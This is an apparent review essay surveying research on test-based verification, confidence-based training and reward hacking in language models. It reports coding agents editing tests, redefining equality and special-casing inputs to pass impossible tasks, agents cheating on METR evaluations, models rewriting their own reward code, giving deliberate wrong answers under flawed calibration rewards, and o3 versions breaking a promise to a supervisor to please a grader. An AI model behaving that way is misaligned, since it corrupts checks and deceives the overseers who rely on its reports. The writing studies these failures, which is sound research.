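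To find the best number of tries, Stroebl and colleagues replayed the HumanEval solutions in 1,000 random orders and varied the penalty for a false pass from zero to eight times the benefit of a correct solution. Even though they left computing costs out, the best number of tries was often below ten. When the penalty was four times the benefit, it was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, and when the penalty was high enough, it was zero. For some model families, false passes built up slowly and many more tries were worthwhile at low penalties, a difference the researchers could not explain.

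The models in this study are old, and a current model would solve most of these exercises on its first try. The limit still applies wherever wrong solutions can pass the tests. The size of the gap is less certain for current agents, partly because people wrote the tests in this study, whereas agents often write their own.

### New attempts or better checks

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the HumanEval and MBPP solutions and added data from harder programming contests, mathematics, science questions and real software repairs. Given enough tries, one model produced at least one correct answer for 98 per cent of the mathematics problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43 per cent of them.

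Iyengar presents the link between accuracy and false passes as a replication, but measures a different rate. Stroebl and colleagues' main result is that the share of *passing* solutions that are wrong falls as models improve. Iyengar measures the share of *wrong* solutions that pass, and on HumanEval this rises with ability, from 1.5 per cent for a weak model to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Both trends can occur together. If the weak model were right 10 per cent of the time and the strong one 90 per cent, 12 per cent of the weak model's passing solutions would be wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the strong model's. The strong model would make far fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them would pass the tests, perhaps because they are closer to being right. Designers therefore can't assume that a test's error rate will stay the same when they change the model.

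Asking for more verdicts on each answer helps only if it raises the ratio of correct to wrong answers accepted. Iyengar compared one verdict from a language model with the majority of nine. On a set of mathematics problems, using the majority raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2 per cent and of correct ones by 2.6 per cent, and accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges in the pool. On graduate-level science questions, using the majority led to the acceptance of a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

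Iyengar advises designers to run the model on a small set of tasks with known answers before dividing the budget, record how often the model and the check are wrong, and use these rates to choose the number of attempts and verdicts. On new tasks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

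How strict the check should be also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. An agent with one attempt resolved 32.5 per cent of a set of real software issues. Discarding patches that a checker rated below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1 per cent, because the checker also rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. With four or more attempts, Iyengar's method chose a stricter standard.

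Iyengar advises moving the remaining budget to unsolved tasks once one answer has passed, since further answers of the same quality can't improve the chance of being right. In simulations on the programming contests, this raised success by about half a percentage point over a fixed plan. But Iyengar scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, so an extra try never counts as harmful. Stroebl and colleagues penalize false passes, so they find that the best number of tries is small. Someone who would rather have no program than a faulty one should follow their stopping rule.

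Moving effort to the hardest problems also risks wasting tries and accepting wrong answers. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that when the budget is too small for a problem, the best plan gives it few tries or none. The *k*th independent try at a problem with success rate *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ to the chance of solving it, which is small when *p* is tiny or when earlier tries have almost certainly succeeded. With a reliable check, using a related model's record on the same problems to choose which one to try next raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14 to 27 per cent. That advantage almost disappeared when the check accepted 5 per cent of wrong answers. If a model solves a problem on one try in a hundred, such a check produces about five false passes for every correct one.

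### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent that writes its own tests can make the same mistake in the tests as in the program. If it misreads the task, it may write a program that returns 10 instead of 12 and a test that expects 10.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests that five language models write. They took faulty programs that the models had written, left out those that were easy to catch, and had each model write tests for the rest. When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty program, the tests caught about 14 per cent of the faults. When it started afresh from the task description alone, they caught about 25 per cent. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

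Neither the number of tests nor the share of the program they ran explained the difference. In many cases, tests written from the description alone triggered the faulty behaviour less often, yet they detected more faults. This suggests that a model that has seen the code tends to record the program's wrong output as the expected output. The tests written from the description alone still missed three quarters of the faults.

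In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84 per cent of the tests that models wrote from faulty code treated the fault as correct behaviour, while only 2.98 per cent exposed it. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) reports that models wrote worse tests when shown a solution that might be wrong, and favoured that solution even when prompted not to.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) suggests where the leniency comes from. When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs for the tests, their solutions passed up to 40 per cent more often than on the true tests. When models supplied random inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, the solutions passed at most 5 per cent more often. The solutions still failed some of the tests the models wrote, so those tests were biased but not useless.

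These experiments don't show that the models chose lenient tests in order to pass, since an agent that wanted a correct program could also choose lenient tests by mistake.

Tests that agents write themselves can also be too strict. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, ran agents' tests on 82,579 correct and incorrect patches for 619 software issues. Even with the best configuration, the tests classified every patch correctly for only 9.21 per cent of the issues. They rejected 88.6 per cent of incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2 per cent of correct ones. Tests from another configuration rejected 74.1 per cent of incorrect patches and accepted 76.5 per cent of correct ones.

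If those averages are treated as fixed rates, retrying changes which tests are better. Suppose half of all attempts are correct. With one attempt, the agent gets a correct patch past the stricter tests 25 per cent of the time and past the more lenient ones 38 per cent of the time. With unlimited attempts, it ends up with a correct patch about 81 per cent of the time using the stricter tests and 75 per cent using the lenient ones. The stricter tests reject many correct patches, but they also pass fewer incorrect ones.

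### How much an agent learns from its own tests

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) followed ten recent coding agents through sequences of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. The agents ran tests before 97 per cent of their 55,487 submissions. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests for that request 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent for all submissions. The odds of success were therefore only about 4 per cent higher after a passing run than overall. Of the submissions that failed, 59 per cent followed a passing run.

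A second model re-examined suspicious cases and attributed only 795 of 4,787 failed requests to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. The failed requests included ones where the agent broke earlier work. The agents did little better as reviewers, and were right 53 per cent of the time when asked whether a finished program was correct.

More testing may not help much either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts at real software issues. For four models, it compared the usual prompt with one that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. The number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When agents wrote their own tests, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on issues they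 failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved. This is probably because hard issues prompt more testing rather than because testing causes failure. A long record of checks can therefore be a sign of a difficult problem, much as a late pass is in resampling.

An outside verdict helped more. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair after each failed request, the share of sequences that ended with every test passing rose from 51 to 59 per cent. For two of the models, repeating this message had diminishing returns, and more than 40 per cent of the failures remained after eight rounds. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the message three times. The repairs also broke more code that had been working. Because the same hidden tests triggered the messages and scored the final result, the experiment could not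 detect a repair that passed those tests without meeting the request.

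## Experiments on training models toward their own confidence

Coding agents learned little from the tests they wrote for themselves, but running a test at least produces a new measurement. Some researchers have trained language models without any check, by rewarding them for how sure they are of what they write.

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In confidence training, the reward is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so this training doesn't require the correct answer.

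### Two measures of being sure

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability. If *p*ⱼ is the probability of token *j*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. *Self-certainty* measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread over the *V* tokens in the vocabulary:

S = −(1/*V*) Σ ln(*V* *p*ⱼ)

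Self-certainty is zero when a model's next-token probabilities are all equal and rises as they become less equal. Researchers average either self-certainty or entropy over all the tokens in a response, then reward high self-certainty or low entropy.

Suppose a model has to answer a multiple-choice question with one of four letters, and its vocabulary contains nothing else.

| Probabilities of the four letters | Entropy | Self-certainty |
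|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.27 |

By both measures, the model is more confident in the second row than in the first. The measures differ on the third row, where the model is undecided between two letters but has almost ruled out the others. Self-certainty is highest there because it depends heavily on how small the smallest probabilities are. Neither formula uses the correct answer, so the reward is the same if the 0.85 belongs to a wrong letter.

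### Gains without an answer key

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded models for low entropy. They trained six models with up to about 8 billion parameters on five sets of problems, from grade-school arithmetic to doctoral-level science. Every model scored higher on every set after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2 to 82.3 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 11.0 to 27.0 per cent on the 30 harder problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

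Part of the gain came from learning to put the final answer where the marking program looks for it. When the researchers rewarded only correct formatting, the same model reached 77.4 and 15.6 per cent. Confidence training did better than this control in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and problem set.

On four of the five sets, however, the researchers trained and tested the models on the same problems. The models never saw the answers, so this wasn't cheating, but the results are weak evidence of how well the models would do on new problems. The fifth set, the grade-school problems, had separate training and test questions. On that set, the weakest model improved from 38 to 49 per cent, and the other five gained at most about one percentage point.

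Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded self-certainty instead. They trained models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and tested them on other problems, including programming tasks. The results for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, were:

| Training | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Writing code | Reasoning about code |
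|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Rewarded for self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty was nearly as good a reward as the answer key on mathematics, and a better one on code. The method also worked on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but only after Zhao and colleagues changed the training settings. With the original settings, the 7-billion-parameter model would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, more often as training went on.

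### Why confidence can be a guide

Confidence training can raise accuracy if the model's more common answer is usually right. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them 60 per cent of the time. If this more common answer is correct on 70 per cent of the problems, accuracy starts at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 per cent. Training the model to always give that answer raises accuracy to 70 per cent. If the more common answer is correct on only 30 per cent of the problems, the same training lowers accuracy from 46 to 30 per cent. The model's confidence rises from 60 to 100 per cent in both cases.

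*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this sharpening for a related reward, in which a model answers each problem several times and earns reward for agreeing with its own majority. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. A round of training carried to its optimum then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60 per cent would rise to 80, 92 and then 97 per cent over three such rounds. Real updates move the probability in the same direction, but by less.

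Training a model toward its own confidence multiplies its odds, as passing readings do for an agent, but without anyone checking anything. The conservation rule doesn't limit training, because training changes the model's probabilities directly.

He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases the model only became surer of the answer it already favoured, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. When they trained it on each of six problems where its surest response was mostly wrong, it began to answer two other problems correctly. So confidence training can help a model on problems outside the training set while making it surer of its mistakes on those it trained on.

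If designers know where a model's confidence is trustworthy, they can reward it only there. In *Know When to Explore*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added a certainty reward to the usual reward for correct answers. It favoured certainty on problems the model solved more than 60 per cent of the time and discouraged it on harder ones. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy was 2.9 points higher than with ordinary training, and on the 2025 AIME it was 1.3 points higher. But the method needs an answer key to determine which problems the model is solving.

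### Raising the score without better answers

Whether training on self-certainty is stable depends on how the score enters the training. Zhao and colleagues tried adjusting the model directly to make its self-certainty as high as possible. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. In the version that produced their good results, the model writes several responses to each problem, and self-certainty only determines how much weight each response gets:

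weight = (self-certainty − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Three responses with scores of 10, 11 and 12 get weights of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do three with scores of 20, 21 and 22. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for becoming surer of every response by the same amount, just as a bonus on every question taught the agent nothing under decoupled approval. But the pressure towards certainty never disappears, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the surest response a large weight even when its score is only slightly higher than the others.

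The relative version also failed when a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This gamed the scorer without altering it, raising the model's average score while its accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current version of the model did the scoring instead.

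Entropy rewards failed more dramatically in the same study. After a few updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. Endless repetition is easy to predict, so its entropy is low. Prabhudesai and colleagues may have avoided this because they started from models that already followed instructions well, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter model often repeated itself before training.

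### When confidence and accuracy part

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, measured accuracy every 20 updates. With self-certainty as the reward, four models scored as follows on MATH500:

| Updates | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 58.7% | 59.1% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 64.6% |
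| 60 | 49.6% | 56.3% | 51.8% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 53.2% | 52.2% | 67.0% |

Two of the models peaked at around 20 updates, about a third of the way through the training problems, and later fell below their starting scores. Qwen3-4B declined from the beginning, although an entropy reward raised its score on the same test to 79.8 per cent after 60 updates. The mathematics specialist improved throughout, as one would expect if the answers it favoured were more often right.

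These results conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 7,500 problems with the same reward and found that its accuracy held up over two full passes. The two teams used different training software, and some difference in settings probably explains the conflict. A later study by He and colleagues tuned the settings for five confidence rewards and found that the settings affected how soon accuracy fell but seldom prevented the fall.

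Even the early gain came mostly from better formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of MATH500 responses from Qwen2.5-3B that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 260 before training to 288 after 20 updates. Over the same period, the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. It then fell to 261 after 40 updates.

Part of the later decline may have come from the models checking their work less. Zhang and colleagues tracked words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which often mark a change of direction in a model's reasoning. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 5.4 to 3.4 per cent over 80 updates.

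In one example, they asked Qwen3-1.7B for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by *x*² − 1. Before training with an entropy reward, the model found the correct answer, −13*x* + 3, but kept going back over the signs and whether to write it as 3 − 13*x* until it reached its length limit without submitting anything. After 40 updates, it solved the problem briefly and stopped. After 80, it added up the coefficients incorrectly and submitted −5*x* + 3 without checking. Before this training, the model behaved like Bostrom's paperclip counter, which keeps checking a finished job. Some confidence training stopped the repeated checking, but more of it removed checks that the model needed.

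He and colleagues ran much longer experiments with a set of about 17,000 problems. With their most stable settings, models collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the problems. How a model failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition. Models rewarded for self-certainty or by majority voting degraded most slowly. In writing tasks, where there may be no single correct answer, *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a similar drift towards formulaic text.

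### Why more problems can make it worse

The number of training problems also mattered. In He and colleagues' experiments with majority voting, training stayed stable for 600 updates with 128 problems or fewer but became unstable with 512 or more. They chose one set of 32 problems so that the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on this set made the model sure of its wrong answers to those problems, but it still improved on separate tests.

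Ding (2026) offers an explanation in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. With *N* training problems, the parameters that affect only one problem get 1/*N* of the training signal, while a parameter that shifts every answer the same way, such as a general preference for a particular number, gets the signal from all of them. Adding problems makes the model slower to settle on a separate answer to each one, so the shared preference has longer to take over.

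In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and the model starts by giving its favourite with probability *p*. It samples three answers and earns reward for agreeing with the majority. Collapse begins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.0962 / *F*)), where *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

Here λ measures how strongly the shared preference affects each answer. If λ is 0.1, the limit is about 500 problems when *p* is 0.62 and about 4,500 when *p* is 0.73. When *p* is above 0.79, the simplified model doesn't collapse at any size. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, but the theory was poor at predicting the outcomes of individual runs.

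After a complete collapse, the model gives the same answer to every problem, so its samples always agree and its reward is 1. Shared errors also limited how much the panel of judges discussed earlier could establish by majority vote, but here the training creates those errors by rewarding agreement.

A check that examines the answer held up better when He and colleagues trained models on a puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution to this puzzle is much easier than finding one, and the models were rewarded according to their own verdicts on whether each solution worked. The verdicts became less accurate at around 200 updates, as the models exploited them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. These models also solved the puzzle more accurately than those trained on entropy. In their survey of such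 methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

### Paying for accurate confidence

Rewarding correct answers can also make a model overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that it did so for Qwen3-4B across seven tasks, whereas training the model to imitate example answers left its confidence close to its accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) explains that, unless the reward also favours variety, a policy that maximises expected accuracy puts all its probability on one correct response. Training then pushes the model towards certainty, and the model carries that certainty over to new questions that it gets wrong.

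Designers could instead ask the model to state its confidence and reward it for being *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that some such rewards give the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

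One such rule is Brier-2, named after a standard score for forecasts. If the model states confidence *c*, it earns 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² for a correct answer and −2*c*² for a wrong one. Suppose its best attempt is correct with probability *p*. Its expected reward is highest when it honestly states *c* = *p*, and is then

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1)

The expected reward for an honest attempt is negative whenever *p* is below one half. The model then does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near zero, which earns about zero. The Brier-1 rule replaces each 2 in the reward with a 1, so the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes *p*², which is never negative.

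| Chance that the best attempt is correct | Honest attempt, Brier-1 | Honest attempt, Brier-2 | Deliberate error at confidence near 0, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |

Under Brier-2, making a real attempt and stating zero confidence would not work either, because a correct answer at zero confidence earns −1, so the model has to make sure that it is wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that a rule that rewards calibration is safe only if a correct answer at near-zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. Brier-2 fails this condition, as does a logarithmic rule called Log-1, under which a deliberate error earns more on average than a real attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65 per cent. If the reward covers only calibration and not correctness, a deliberate error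 earns more unless the model is certain to be right.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under each rule. With the two rules that rewarded only calibration, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. The other rules had less uniform effects. One set asked questions about source texts, some of which the researchers had removed at random:

| Reward rule | Easy questions correct | Medium | Hard |
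|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Compared with training on correctness alone, training with Brier-2 lost 16 per cent of the correct answers to easy questions and 54 per cent of those to hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up mainly where it was likely to fail. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The model could often have correctly answered the questions it gave up on, although declining can be sensible when a wrong answer does harm.

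On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy under Brier-2 and Log-1 fell to almost zero, even on the easy questions, which the model could otherwise answer 53 per cent of the time. Overconfidence might explain this. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time but always states 90 per cent confidence has an expected Brier-2 reward of −0.06, so until it learns to state its confidence accurately, it gains by giving up. On another set of mathematics problems, Brier-2 hardly changed accuracy, even on questions the model usually got wrong, so a model with an incentive to give up will not necessarily learn to do so.

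Brier-1 and the other rules that meet the safety condition mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The Brier-log hybrid was an exception. It lowered accuracy on the easy questions among the difficult mathematics problems from 53 to 33 per cent, although it gives no reason to answer wrongly. Log-1 also became harmless when Tan and colleagues reduced the weight on its logarithms to about 0.19. In theory, deliberate errors still earn more reward under that version when the chance of success is below about 1.3 per cent, but designers can prevent this by not letting the model state a confidence below about half a per cent.

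### From answers to actions

The models in these experiments answered written questions, with no sensors to read or tamper with and no way to gather evidence. Training selected whatever reasoning and wording went with a high score, and there is no evidence that a model planned to deceive itself or even represented its own confidence as a goal. Token probabilities also differ from credence about the outcome, since a model can be sure of every next word in a wrong solution. Rewarding credence itself can work for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, but it would be unsafe if training could raise the credence without evidence.

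The fall in words such as "wait" and "check" could still matter for an agent that acts. If the agent stops checking once its confidence is high enough, training it towards confidence could make it stop too soon. This would be the opposite of the problem Bostrom worried about, in which an agent never stops.

A badly chosen calibration rule could do more direct harm. Suppose the factory agent has a 30 per cent chance of making a good batch of clips and must state its confidence under Brier-2. If it tries to make a good batch and reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is −0.12. If it leaves the camera alone, destroys the clips and reports a confidence of zero, its report is accurate and its reward is zero, which is higher. Nobody has tested this with an agent that can act on the world, but the arithmetic is the same as for the questions.

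## Experiments on language models that work for the grader's verdict

Under the wrong calibration rule, the factory agent would earn more reward by destroying its clips, but it would destroy them only if it aimed at reward. Turner objected that trained agents generally don't aim at reward. To test whether language models do, researchers need tasks where satisfying the grader requires different actions from doing what people asked.

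### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks from two existing collections of programming problems. A language model altered the tests to conflict with the written specification. If a function should return 4 when given 2, the *one-off* version changes the test to require 5. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

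An agent that obeys these instructions has almost no chance of passing the tests, so an agent's pass rate is nearly equal to its cheating rate.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on real software repairs and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. On short problems in a single file, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

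Some agents edited the tests. Others redefined equality so that every comparison came out true, had the function count its own calls and give a different answer the second time, or recognised the test's input and returned whatever value would pass. Editing a test or redefining equality is clearly measurement tampering. Recognising the input is more like putting the hard rock in the vault, since the test still works as built. On the conflicting repair tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

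On the conflicting short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with a loose prompt but only 1 per cent with the strict one. A model that meets a contradiction might reasonably take the tests as the better guide to what the user wants, and this probably explains much of GPT-5's cheating on these problems. The explanation is less convincing for o3, which still cheated 33 per cent of the time under the strict prompt, and for the repair tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time under strict instructions and 66 per cent under looser ones.

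Zhong and colleagues also let agents that found an error in a task end the run by submitting a phrase asking for human help. On the conflicting repair tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. An agent determined to pass would not choose to end the run without a pass, so GPT-5 and o3 were apparently not determined to pass in most of these runs.

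Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of that ability. It also stopped agents from editing the tests, but it didn't stop the other three methods of cheating.

Trained models can also go further than editing a test. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on increasingly serious ways to game a task. In fewer than 1 per cent of trials, the models then rewrote their own reward code without being trained to do so.

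### How often agents cheat on long tasks

Agents also cheat on evaluations that were not designed to be impossible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16 per cent of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours.

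This is a share of successes, not of all attempts, so it can be higher on long tasks even if agents cheat no more often on them. Suppose an agent gets away with cheating on 5 per cent of its attempts, however long the task. If it honestly completes 80 per cent of the short tasks and 26 per cent of the long ones, cheating accounts for about 6 per cent of its successes on short tasks and 16 per cent on long ones. The 16 per cent therefore doesn't show whether long tasks make agents more likely to cheat. We can use it to judge how far to trust a success on a long task, but it is a minimum, because it leaves out any cheating that METR missed.

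Counting cheating as success can greatly raise a model's headline score. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that, in the same evaluation, the horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

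The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR found the model's open cheating partly reassuring, because people would probably catch more serious problems too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Cheating rates show that models exploit weak checks, but not whether they are thinking about the grader when they do. A model that has learned to edit failing tests might do so out of habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such habits from behavior aimed at the grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The kind of model Turner describes, which reliably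 earns reward without thinking about a grader, is not reward-seeking in this sense.

A reward-seeker is hard to tell apart from a model that aims to do what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. But if both came to believe that the grader rewards something else, only the reward-seeker should change its behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals, written as if the new preference were real. The documents covered what people and graders prefer but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might have copied the behaviour. Putting the preference in the prompt would not work well. The claims are false and often odd (for instance, that OpenAI's leadership insists on one way of writing loops),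 so a model might not believe them, or it might recognise the prompt as a test. In one of the team's examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between a grader and users as a test and wrote the code the users preferred.

Their first version of the experiment changed one preference at a time, and it failed. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law requires a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns graders like a style might use it because it assumes users like it too.

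The final version therefore sets two authorities against each other:

1. Choose a harmless point of style with two options, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double.
3. Train another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use single quotes.

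If the first copy uses single quotes in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap. For their main comparisons, the researchers used the difference in log-odds rather than percentage points, because a style that a model already uses 98 per cent of the time can hardly become more common.

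The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In most cases, the model's behaviour shifted most towards the preferences of the authority it had learned to please. For example, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the grader-pleasing version's use of one coding style by 81 points. The exception was the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

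### What changed as o3 was trained

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in a single run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Three points of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions gave 36 combinations, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each version for each combination. The fourth authority was European law, which they included as a control because they expected it to have little influence on programming.

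The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 sets of programming tasks grew from the early to the late versions, whether the other authority was the users, the leadership or the law. Gaps in conflicts that didn't involve the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later versions were just better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The increase was clear on short Python problems but small and uncertain on some other sets, including a standard set of agentic programming exercises, and the researchers don't know why.

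Quotation marks are a trivial matter, so the team repeated the comparison with honesty. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then finds that it can't complete its task without it. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards completing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

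| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Reversing the preferences changes the early version's odds of breaking the promise by a factor of about two, and the late version's by a factor of about 68. In one run that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it stayed honest, and then made the promise and broke it. A second test, which pressures the model to falsify records for a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

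The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so we can't conclude that they taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards completion left that rate nearly unchanged, while believing that the grader rewards honesty lowered it to 9 per cent. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest in general. The two columns can still be compared, because both copies read about honesty, but the 87 per cent on its own shows little about what the documents did.

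### Models that had learned to cheat

The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing unit tests until they learned to edit the test files. With gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on one point of style rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the one that had learned to cheat. With Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that particular trick. The larger increase for gpt-oss-120b fits Redwood's impression that it had adopted reward-seeking faster than Kimi.

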